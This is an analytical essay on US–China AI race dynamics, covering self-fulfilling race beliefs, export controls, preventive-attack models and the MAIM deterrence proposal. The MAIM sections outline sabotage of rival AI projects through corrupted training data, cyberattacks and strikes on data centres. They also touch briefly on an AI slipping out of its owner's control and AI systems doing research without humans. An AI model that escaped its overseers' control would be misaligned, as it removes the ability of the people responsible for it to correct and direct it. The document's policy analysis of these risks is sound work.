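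A government can reason correctly from its evidence and still help start a race that neither side wants. Suppose, as in the invented game between two states, that China should race once it sees more than a 12.5 per cent chance that the United States is racing. It starts out thinking the chance is 10 per cent. It also thinks that a racing United States would be 90 per cent likely to restrict chip exports, and that a United States that was not racing would be 30 per cent likely to do so, to keep good chips out of Chinese weapons. If the restrictions come, China should raise its estimate to (0.1 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3), or 25 per cent, and start racing. Its decision would change even if a racing United States were only 1.3 times as likely to impose restrictions as one that was not racing.

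Expecting a rival to race can cause a race only in a trust dilemma, where each state would rather hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would race whatever it expected the other to do, so misjudging the rival makes no difference. Someone who thinks a decisive strategic advantage is easy to get and safe to use should therefore expect a race anyway, while someone who doubts this has more reason to worry that what leaders say could start one.

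### Creating an enemy, a race or an advantage

Fear of an AI race can make another country hostile even if no race starts. If the United States cuts off chip exports because it fears a race, Chinese leaders may decide that it wants to keep their country poor. They might retaliate by withholding minerals or breaking off talks, while still treating AI as an ordinary industry. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this hostility would make a later race more dangerous, because teams take fewer precautions when they care more about who wins.

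A race can also produce new weapons without giving anyone an advantage. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) notes that Germany took up chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Both sides ended up with a weapon that made soldiers suffer more but gave neither a significant military advantage.

Believing in a decisive advantage sometimes helps to create it. A government that expects a decisive result will pay for work that no company would fund, which can bring a weapon forward by many years if the weapon is feasible. If American leaders believed that AI could find every Chinese submarine, they might spend enough on satellites and underwater drones to make it true.

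A government that announces a race for a decisive prize can also reduce its own chance of winning, because it gives rivals a reason to copy, steal or sabotage its work. *Against racing to AGI* describes a five-level scale of computer security. At the highest level, a developer can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are probably at the second or third level, and they could not reach the fourth or fifth with a few months of quick fixes.

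Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think that a decisive advantage may require a gap of many generations between AI systems. Their example is a state whose AI has reached level 30 while its competitors' AI is at level 15. A rival that panics and steals the leader's models may stay only a level or two behind. Expecting a race would then have helped bring one about, without giving either state the decisive advantage they expected.

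### The German bomb

After German chemists split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938, physicists who had fled from Hitler feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible. It mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The fear was reasonable, since Germany had begun uranium research that year and had some of the world's best physicists.

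By 1942 the fear of a German atomic bomb was out of date. The German army had decided a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it handed the research to civilians, who never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Meanwhile, the United States was starting the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion, roughly a thousand times what Germany spent.

In late 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that the Germans had given up, but almost everyone else stayed. By then the project had factories, a large staff and a possible use against Japan, so it no longer depended on the fear of a German bomb that had started it.

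Germany did not know how big the American project was, so it did not respond to it. In August 1945, German physicists in British custody at first refused to believe the news from Hiroshima. The Soviet Union learned of the project and did respond. American and British scientists had stopped publishing research on fission to keep it from Germany, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that their silence pointed to a secret weapons programme. Soviet spies supplied much more information. The Soviet Union began a small project in 1943, turned it into a crash programme after Hiroshima and tested its first bomb in August 1949.

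Fear of Germany led the United States to build the atomic bomb, which it alone had for four years, but the race that followed was with the Soviet Union. Secrecy meant to keep information from Germany had alerted the Soviets. The case shows how hard it is to stop a large project when the reason for it disappears. It doesn't show that Roosevelt was wrong to act in 1939, when nobody could know how far Germany would get.

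### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. An American intelligence estimate of August 1958 judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy and other Democrats accused President Dwight Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap", and Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 election.

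The gap in fact favoured the United States. The first Soviet missile was so cumbersome that the Soviet Union deployed only about four. Satellite photographs helped American analysts see their mistake, and by September 1961 they had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap. The administration kept expanding the American arsenal anyway, though by less than the air force wanted. By the end of the decade the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 41 submarines that carried nuclear missiles.

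In October 1961 an American official announced how far ahead the United States was. The following year Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, which many historians see partly as a cheap way to make up for his lack of long-range ones. After the crisis that followed, the Soviet Union built intercontinental missiles rapidly, and around 1970 it overtook the United States in numbers, creating the gap that Americans had wrongly feared in 1958.

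It is less certain that the American build-up caused the Soviet one. The Soviet Union had its own reasons to want equality with the United States, and its missile designers and generals wanted larger programmes. *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg, 2020) cites studies from the 1970s in which the strategist Albert Wohlstetter denied that the United States had started the race. It also cites Colin Gray, who traced arms competitions to many causes particular to each nation. Such doubts prompted several Cold War studies of whether each side was reacting to the other, including a classified RAND study in the late 1960s. According to War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, the people behind these studies worried that the action-reaction model had led to deeply flawed American policy.

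The missile gap is much stronger evidence that a false belief can lead a country to build weapons. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, Belfield and Ruhl (2022) argue that mistaken fears have led the United States to rush into military technologies it didn't necessarily need. They borrow the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up badly matched to the dangers a state faces. Khrushchev's boasts complicate the missile gap example, because he wanted Americans to overestimate him. A country that is behind in AI might also exaggerate its progress to deter its rivals, and so help to start a race it would probably lose.

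### Who promotes the idea of an AI race

In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the country leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Paul Scharre warned in *Killer Apps* (CNAS, 2019) that such talk of an AI arms race is itself dangerous, because countries that believe they are in one may rush unsafe systems into use.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of race rhetoric from the risks of an actual race. They worried that both could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation instead. They thought the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) took up their argument and concluded that an AI race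 had long been under way. Both works explain how race rhetoric could do harm, but neither measures whether it has.

*When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines how technology companies have used the story of a race with China. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by one of the study's authors, dates American fears of losing an AI race to the release of China's national AI plan in 2017. In 2018, after Facebook's Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

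Others wanted military contracts. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. His company won a $249 million defence deal in 2022. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America "Must Win the AI War". Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner set up an investment fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

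People who promote the idea of an AI race do not all want the same policies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic uses the race to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, while the investor Marc Andreessen uses it to argue against safety regulation. This makes a coordinated campaign less likely, but it also shows that the idea is useful to people with very different aims. Some promoters stand to make money from the idea and may also sincerely believe it.

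The best evidence that the story has influenced policy concerns the Biden administration. In 2021, a national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer reports that people connected with the commission and with CSET moved into government and helped design the export controls of October 2022. After ChatGPT appeared the following month, officials became more interested in the idea that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly and give whoever built it lasting dominance. Amadori and colleagues quote an Axios account in which senior Biden officials privately said every move was intended to keep China from winning in AI.

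These appointments show that believers in a race had access to power, but officials might have made the same decisions without them, in response to ChatGPT and China's own plans.

Talk of a race has also affected the debate over regulation. Announcing a 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race", Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden American developers with European-style rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the restraint that countries give up in the name of such a race the "Regulation Sacrifice". It argues that the same rhetoric has reduced international efforts to non-binding statements of principle.

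*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, where speakers also used China as a warning against regulation. Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia AI, accepted that something had to be done but cautioned senators against adopting rules like China's. Speakers could therefore cite China either as a competitor that would exploit American rules or as an example of what such rules lead to.

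### Predicting that AI will become a security matter

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht describes how a prediction can come true without any foreign rival reacting to it. He examines the widespread forecast that national security agencies will soon take charge of advanced AI. He uses "securitisation" to mean moving control over a technology from civilian and commercial hands to the security services.

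In Leicht's account, several groups have reasons to predict securitisation. Leading AI companies could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors, and defence companies could win contracts. Safety advocates may hope that Republicans who dislike regulating commercial products will accept safeguards on a strategic technology. Other organisations then adjust their proposals to fit the policy they expect. Britain had just renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute when he was writing in March 2025. As more people prepare for securitisation, more money and legislation go towards it, and fewer people ask whether it is a good idea.

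Leicht gives evidence that this hadn't happened yet. Defence contracts for AI were small, and when Trump presented Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion of private money in computing power for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian uses. The Chinese government seemed no more involved with its AI companies than with its carmakers, and much less than with its main arms manufacturers. Leicht accepts that an outside shock could still bring the security services in.

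Leicht's argument is a plausible description of how Washington works, but it is an essay, not a study of particular decisions. A prediction of securitisation might also be widespread because it is correct. To show that the prediction itself contributes to securitisation, a researcher would need cases in which an agency changed its plans because of the prediction and not because of what AI could do. Leicht also thinks securitisation would be hard to reverse, since secret information stays secret and agencies defend their budgets. The Manhattan Project supports him, as it continued after the German threat had gone.

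### How Beijing reads chip controls

Export controls cost American companies sales, so a Chinese official has more reason to take them seriously than words alone. But the official still cannot tell exactly what the controls are for, because a government trying to keep chips out of Chinese weapons might ban the same products as one trying to secure permanent dominance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes American policy as an effort to slow Chinese companies' development of advanced models, and warns that it could lead to conflict.

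Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls and Chinese responses lead both sides to adopt harsher measures. China has encouraged its companies to replace American chips with Huawei's. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bank of China announcement of a trillion yuan in investment and a report that China had told its leading AI experts to avoid travelling to the United States. According to Zhang (2026), an American regulator tightened its restrictions on electronics-testing laboratories in China and Hong Kong on 30 April 2026, and Beijing protested sharply.

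China wanted to depend less on foreign chips before the US export controls of October 2022. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made self-reliance in advanced industries an official aim in 2015. But Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy domestic chips while they could get better ones from Nvidia. By taking that choice away, the United States gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have struggled to win.

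Experts disagree about whether the controls have held China back. Phenomenal World (2025), an online publication on political economy, argues that they were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as contained it. UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, says Huawei's Ascend 910C chip is comparable to top American chips. Feith, in a piece published by the Hudson Institute, argues that China's best AI chips are much less capable than America's and that computing power is likely to decide the contest.

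In a debate that IT Brief UK reported, an opponent of unrestricted chip sales pointed out that DeepSeek's chief executive has said his company's problem is bans on chips, not a lack of money. Both sides of the debate may be right, because controls can hurt Chinese developers now and still leave China with a stronger chip industry in ten years. In that case, the American lead would last for a while but be harder to regain once lost.

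Loosening the controls has not restored trust. In July 2025 the United States told Nvidia that it could resume selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier restrictions. Within weeks, Chinese officials had summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied. UTS commentary from that August predicted that China would push harder for self-sufficiency, and said that the pressure on Nvidia also helped Beijing in its negotiations with Washington. The episode is therefore hard to interpret, because a government could raise such concerns out of fear of American domination or to get a better trade deal and more business for Huawei.

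So far these reactions are evidence of hostility and a race to build chips, but not of a Chinese race to superintelligence. A country that mainly wanted AI for its factories and hospitals would also want a supply of chips that a foreign government could not cut off. The danger is that American officials will see new Chinese chip factories and data centres as preparations for a bid to dominate the world.

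### Whether this is an arms race

In 2021, Scharre wrote that there was no AI arms race. He used a definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, which requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries at once, caused by military competition between them and not by domestic factors. Military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while in an arms race it grows by more than 10 per cent and sometimes by 20 to 25 per cent. One estimate put American military spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget.

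The Pentagon's requests for AI have since risen, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024 according to Transformer, or roughly 31 per cent a year before inflation. These figures clearly use a narrower definition of AI than the $5 billion estimate, so the two can't be compared directly. The rise doesn't contradict Scharre, because Wallace's test applies to a country's total military spending. To raise a $700 billion budget by 10 per cent through AI alone, the Pentagon would have had to add $70 billion, bringing its AI spending to fifteen times the 2020 level. Repeating the test for 2026 would require later figures for both countries, and China doesn't publish what its military spends on AI.

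The test also leaves out most AI investment, since American technology companies now commit about a hundred times as much each year as the Pentagon's estimated AI research budget in 2020. Scharre argues that counting private investment would weaken the case for calling this an arms race, because most of it has nothing to do with weapons. That argument was strong for military AI in 2021 but is less convincing for AGI. If AGI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a commercial data centre might matter more than a fleet of drones, and a country could lose the military competition without either side's defence budget showing it.

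Scharre prefers to call the situation a security dilemma and asks states not to call it an arms race, since doing so might encourage rivals to hurry. His example of the dangers of haste is the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The case shows that armed forces cut corners when they hurry, but it doesn't show that talk of a race makes them do so, because the pressure came from a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival.

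Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, also rejects the word "race". The choice of word matters in practice because a race has a finishing line and a winner. A government that thinks it is in a race for a decisive strategic advantage cannot accept losing ground for a year, as it could if it thought it was in a long competition.

### Whether companies would race anyway

Another objection is that AI would advance just as fast if nobody in government had ever mentioned China. Amadori and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that the AGI race that exists in practice is between companies based mostly in the United States. Leicht says these companies need no encouragement from the state because each improvement in a language model can be sold, private investors pay for the next one, and several strong laboratories are trying to overtake each other. Investment surged after ChatGPT's commercial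 success, which had little to do with China.

This objection is probably right about what drives most AI companies. But fear of China can still affect how fast they go by making governments less willing to slow them down. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were racing only against each other, Congress could require all three to complete the same safety tests, and none would lose ground to the others. The usual argument against such a rule is that China would not have to follow it. So a mistaken belief about China could keep a commercial race going even if it played no part in starting it.

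Commercial competition could also set off a race between governments. Chinese military researchers took AlphaGo as a sign of American state power. If they see three companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build AGI first, they may think the United States is racing against China, even if the companies are mostly thinking about their customers and shareholders.

### Telling the causes apart

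The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson devised a simple model of the causes of an arms race. In a reduced version, each country's effort is g + k × its rival's effort, where g represents motives unrelated to the rival and k measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival. If g is 10 and k is 0.5 for both countries, each settles at an effort of 20, and half of that is a reaction to the other. If g is 18 and k is 0.1, each also settles at 20, but only a tenth is a reaction.

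An observer who looked only at spending could not tell these races apart. The difference would appear if one country halved its effort for an unrelated reason, such as a financial crisis. Its rival would at first cut its own effort from 20 to 15 in the race with strong reactions, but only to 19 in the other. The best evidence about AI would therefore come from a change on one side that the other side did nothing to cause. If a collapse in share prices forced American companies to stop building data centres and Chinese projects slowed down soon after, fear of the United States was probably driving them. But Chinese investors might have lost confidence for the same reason as American ones, so a researcher would have to look at projects that the Chinese state pays for.

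Timing can also help show whether expecting a race brought it about. In a self-fulfilling race, Chinese leaders would start a superintelligence programme after American controls or speeches, and would give those as the reason in documents they did not expect foreigners to read. If the programme began before the controls, as the drive for chips did, the controls could at most have made it bigger. Historians could check some claims about the missile gap because archives eventually opened, but governments dealing with AI will have to rely on budgets, chip orders and the movements of leading researchers.

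Researchers could also study countries outside the rivalry. If governments with no reason to fear either the United States or China increased their spending on AI just as quickly, the technology's ordinary benefits would explain much of the growth. Similarly, researchers could check whether American companies hurry out new models after Chinese releases or after those of American competitors. DeepSeek's success is a poor test because its model threatened both American companies' profits and their country's lead.

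## When fear of a rival's advantage leads to sabotage or war

If a government fears a rival's AI, it can try to stop the rival's project instead of trying to stay ahead of it. It could use spies to corrupt the training data, hackers to cut off the power, or missiles to destroy the data centres. Any of these attacks could start a war that neither government wanted.

### Why a stronger rival cannot promise to behave

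War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon gave the commitment problem as one reason states may fail to reach it. A state that is growing stronger can offer generous terms today, but no court can hold it to them once it is strong enough to demand more. Its rival may therefore fight while it still has a chance. Robert Powell argued in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that such promises fail when the shift in power is large and rapid.

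In an invented example, two states dispute a region worth 1, and each holds half. The declining state has a 50 per cent chance of winning the whole region in a war now, at a cost of 0.2, so war is worth 0.3 to it. It would normally keep its half and stay at peace. But the rising state is working on AI that would cut the declining state's chance of winning a later war to 5 per cent. A later war would then be worth 0.75 to the rising state (0.95 minus its own cost of 0.2), so it would concede at most 0.25, which is less than the declining state can expect from war now.

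If p is the chance that power shifts in this way, waiting is worth 0.25p + 0.5(1 − p) to the declining state. This is less than 0.3 only when p is above 80 per cent. That threshold depends on how destructive the war would be.

| | Value of war now | Most the rising state would concede later | Declining state attacks if the chance of the shift is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.3 | 0.25 | 80% |
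| The advantage makes a later war free for the rising state | 0.3 | 0.05 | 44% |
| Nuclear retaliation raises the cost of war now to 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.25 | It never attacks |

Even if the shift is certain, the declining state gains by attacking only if its chance of winning would otherwise fall by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. In the starting example, that chance falls by 0.45 and the costs total 0.4. If the same fall happened slowly, the rising state could make up for each small loss with a concession, and the declining state would always do better to wait a little longer. The possibility of an intelligence explosion matters so much to the risk of war because it could make the fall sudden.

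The table assumes that the rising state makes the largest concessions it can accept. If the declining state expected to lose the whole region, it would attack once the chance of the shift passed 40 per cent, even in the starting example. If it expected the rising state to destroy it, and put that loss at −1, the threshold would be about 13 per cent. Even then, the threat of nuclear retaliation would raise the threshold only to 40 per cent, so it would no longer rule out an attack. Nuclear deterrence therefore depends on leaders thinking they can survive the rival's victory, as well as on whether the weapons would survive an attack.

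A government could have good reason to sabotage a project that it would not go to war over. Sabotage would do the government less harm than war, so it can be justified when the shift is less certain. Suppose sabotage carries an expected loss of 0.05, including the risk of escalation, and has an even chance of preventing the shift. In the starting example, it is worthwhile if the shift is more than 40 per cent likely. If the advantage would let the rising state fight a war without losses, the threshold falls to about 22 per cent.

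### Which beliefs make an attack likeliest

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask when leaders would use force to secure the benefits of AGI or deny them to a rival. They assume that rapid progress towards AGI continues, and consider only its political effects. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, explains in his newsletter *Import AI 430* that their framework has four variables.

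Leaders are more tempted to attack a rival if they expect a large, fast and lasting shift in power toward it. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind may think it has time to catch up. Clark concludes that the risk is lower if AI remains a relatively normal technology, and higher if AI systems can improve themselves and change the military balance very quickly.

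Leaders also have to judge whether an attack would work. Destroying a data centre might end a project or only delay it, and the value of a delay depends on how the attacker can use it. A seven-month delay could let a country that is seven months behind draw level, but it would do little for a country five years behind unless that country could attack again.

An attacker also risks retaliation, and a limited strike could grow into a general war. A state can further discourage an attack by making it harder to carry out. Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading AI development over many protected data centres, with spare capacity, so that it doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites.

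The last factor is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either because they expect a war or because they expect the rival to make unacceptable demands once it is stronger. A country can tolerate a very large shift in power if it trusts the state that gains. Britain could not have defended itself against American atomic bombs in 1945, but it had helped to build them and did not consider attacking the factories.

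Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. The dominance doctrine combines roughly these beliefs.

Even so, Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely in absolute terms. Their conditions for an attack are demanding. Leaders would have to believe that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that they could prevent this by force without setting off a general war that might destroy them anyway. Leaders who believe the first may still doubt the second, especially if the rival has nuclear weapons.

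*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the paper, analyses three scenarios and also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The state without AGI has more to fear, but a state that has AGI and expects others to get it is also a declining state. In the invented example, suppose it has a 95 per cent chance of winning a war that would do it no damage, so fighting at once is worth 0.95. If it lets its rival reach an even chance of winning, and war would still do the rival damage worth 0.2, the rival will insist on at least 0.3 and leave it with no more than 0.7. A state with AGI also knows what its AI can do, while a state that wants to prevent a monopoly has to rely on forecasts.

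RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a paper that draws on the history of nuclear proliferation, suggests that uncertainty about what AGI will do could make the pressure to attack especially strong. But it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the size and nearness of the danger are unclear. In the example, a government stays below the threshold for attacking if it doubts that the shift will happen, but not knowing when it will happen makes every month of waiting feel dangerous.

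Clark thinks this research puts people who advise governments in a difficult position. Persuading leaders that AI could transform the world may make them more willing to attack. He considers the alternative of mostly not discussing it and hoping powerful AI turns out to be stabilising. But leaders might then first take the idea seriously during a crisis, when they would have the least time to check whether it was true.

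### The Breakwater game

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack parts of a competitor's AI industry over AGI, so RAND has built a game to study that decision. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces the game, Breakwater, which covers attacks by military force, cyber warfare or other means beyond normal peacetime policy. A government might attack to secure a lead or to stop the competitor from reaching AGI first.

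Some researchers are studying when competitors in an AI race would resort to sabotage or war, and what makes the competition more or less stable. They are also studying how competitors' beliefs about the path and timing of AI development affect their strategies and the risks they accept.

RAND describes what it has learned from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. Readers cannot use them to estimate how likely a real attack is, because players do not suffer the consequences of a war they start. To find out whether belief in a decisive advantage causes attacks, RAND would need to give similar groups of players different forecasts of what AGI could do and compare their decisions.

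### Mutual assured AI malfunction

If states expect rivals to sabotage their most threatening AI projects, they might not start them. This is the central idea of *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks and colleagues call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without being destroyed itself. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished.

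Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would have reason to act whether they expected the project's owner to keep or lose control of a very powerful AI. An owner that kept control could use the AI to threaten rivals' survival, while an AI outside its owner's control could threaten everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and that it needs no treaty to take effect as long as states recognise their situation.

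Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe actions. It starts with spying on a developer's staff, messages and buildings. Next comes covert sabotage by insiders or hackers, who damage training data, models or chips so that the finished AI performs worse than expected. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the developer might blame bad luck. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and then attacks with missiles or bombs. At the top are attacks on many data centres at once and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

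Their case depends on AI projects being easy to damage. They say nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and it would be hard to expand later. Spies and hackers could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

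Mutual assured destruction also needed upkeep. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, so that neither could hope to escape retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings that states will not fortify their largest AI projects. They also want states to:

- explain their escalation ladders to each other, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a war;
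- build large data centres far from cities;
- develop better cyberattacks, so that they don't have to use missiles;
- keep AI chips from reaching extremists and rogue governments;
- allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

They don't want the standoff to last for decades. They suggest that AI systems could eventually carry out some inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules, without revealing its secrets. States that wanted the benefits of more capable AI would have a reason to accept inspections, and doing so would lower the risk of sabotage.

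This proposal conflicts with Burdette and Demelash's advice to make AI infrastructure harder to attack. Protecting data centres well and scattering them widely makes a country a less tempting target, but under MAIM it also makes the country harder to restrain. The timing probably matters. Rivals have little reason to panic if countries spread out their data centres while superintelligence still seems distant, but if a country close to superintelligence suddenly starts to bury its computers, they may strike before it finishes.

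### Detecting a dangerous project

MAIM works only if rivals find out about a project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues are confident that spying would reveal it, and write that at most companies a spy needs only an undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program. But a government that expected sabotage would not rely on such products for its most important project, so rivals might not discover it in time.

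The speed of progress also affects whether rivals notice it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, argues that China would probably have time to notice and respond if AI went from human level to superintelligence over months or years. A sudden software breakthrough might catch China unawares, though such a breakthrough would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

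Spies can also raise false alarms. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is making a secret bid for superintelligence, and that spies would report a bid 80 per cent of the time if there were one and 20 per cent of the time if there were not. After a report, the chance that the bid is real is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31 per cent.

That probability is too low to justify war in the earlier example, even if the shift would let the rival fight a war without losses and a real bid were certain to succeed. But it is high enough to justify sabotage, for which the threshold is 22 per cent. If a government followed this reasoning, more than two-thirds of the projects it attacked would not be bids for superintelligence.

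Inspections could make such mistakes rarer. If they cut the rate of false alarms from 20 to 2 per cent, a report would be correct about 82 per cent of the time. This would protect ordinary AI companies from sabotage, but it would also raise the government's confidence above the 80 per cent threshold for war in the starting example.

### Where to draw the line

A state that wants to deter others has to tell them what it will not accept. During the Cold War, a nuclear explosion over a city would have been unmistakable, but an AI project can move towards superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth provoking a crisis over.

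Jacob Stokes runs into the same difficulty in his report for CNAS, which divides the future into four phases: both the United States and China are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and finally both do. He accepts that these phases might be hard to tell apart if AGI doesn't arrive in a single event and outsiders can't observe its arrival. A plan to attack when the rival is "about to" succeed would then have no clear starting point.

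One possible red line is the point where AI systems do AI research without human researchers, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion. They see it as both a route to a strategic monopoly and the stage at which people are most likely to lose control. It is a better line than "superintelligence" because inspectors could check whether people or AI systems are doing the research. But it is still a matter of degree. If AI did 40 per cent of a company's research one year, 60 per cent the next and 80 per cent the year after, two governments could easily disagree about when the company crossed the line.

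Defenders of MAIM can reply that a threat does not need a precise threshold, because a government that doesn't know exactly what its rival will tolerate may stay well below it. That worked during parts of the Cold War, but it is less suitable for AI, which has so many civilian uses. Staying well below the threshold could mean giving up medical research and economic growth, and few governments would do that when the threshold is undefined.

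### How many targets to attack

As the earlier calculations showed, it is hard to destroy nearly all of a nuclear arsenal, and a country that loses 90 per cent of its missiles can still destroy its enemy's cities. An attack on an AI project can succeed with less destruction, because a developer that loses 90 per cent of its computing power will usually fall far behind schedule.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, is more workable as long as training the best AI requires a few very large data centres. Suppose a project uses ten sites and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of disabling each, independently of the others. The chance of disabling all ten is about 35 per cent, but on average the project loses nine. If it needs at least five to continue, the attack will almost certainly stop it.

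The argument weakens if better software lets one site do what ten did before. It also weakens once the AI exists, because its owner can copy and hide the files that make up the trained model. An attacker would then have to destroy enough chips to keep the owner from running those copies, and the chips might be in hundreds of ordinary data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues say that inspections could still help in a distant future when AI needs fewer or more scattered computers, but sabotage would be less effective.

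Attacking more sites also makes it harder to keep the conflict limited. Disabling one remote research centre could look like a warning, but disabling a hundred commercial data centres might shut down hospitals and banks. The victim would probably see that attack as an act of war.

Attacks might have to be repeated. Stuxnet, the computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues use as a model of covert sabotage, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, but Iran replaced them within months. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 ended work at that site, but Iraq then put more money and people into a secret nuclear programme. Sabotage can therefore delay a programme while convincing the victim that it needs the technology more than before.

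### Whether anyone would believe the threat

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examined the comparison between MAIM and mutual assured destruction soon after Hendrycks and colleagues published it. Nuclear retaliation would leave an aggressor far worse off than if it had done nothing, while the sabotage threatened under MAIM would mainly take away what the project was trying to gain.

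Belief in a decisive strategic advantage makes rivals more eager to sabotage a project, but it also makes the government running the project more willing to risk sabotage, and so harder to deter. Suppose a project costs 100 and would be worth 400 if it succeeded. The government should not start if it expects rivals to disable the project more than 75 per cent of the time. If it thinks success would be worth 10,000, that threshold rises to 99 per cent.

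A rival could add a punishment, such as attacking power stations or military bases. But the harsher the punishment, the less believable it is that a government would carry it out against a nuclear power over a computer program. IAPS points out that even a superintelligence might struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, partly because a state can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks. If leaders accept this, they have less reason to risk a war over the program, and their threats become less convincing.

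Covert sabotage is much more plausible, because it takes few resources and is easy to deny. But secrecy makes it a weaker deterrent. A developer that never learns someone sabotaged its training run loses time but has no reason to abandon the project, and one that does find out may retaliate.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM a compelling idea that started a necessary debate, but rejects a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to control AI. It proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that voluntary restraint fails without the threat of force, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Both may be right about the weakness in the other's plan, since promises are hard to trust when power is shifting and threats of sabotage can make the shift feel more urgent.

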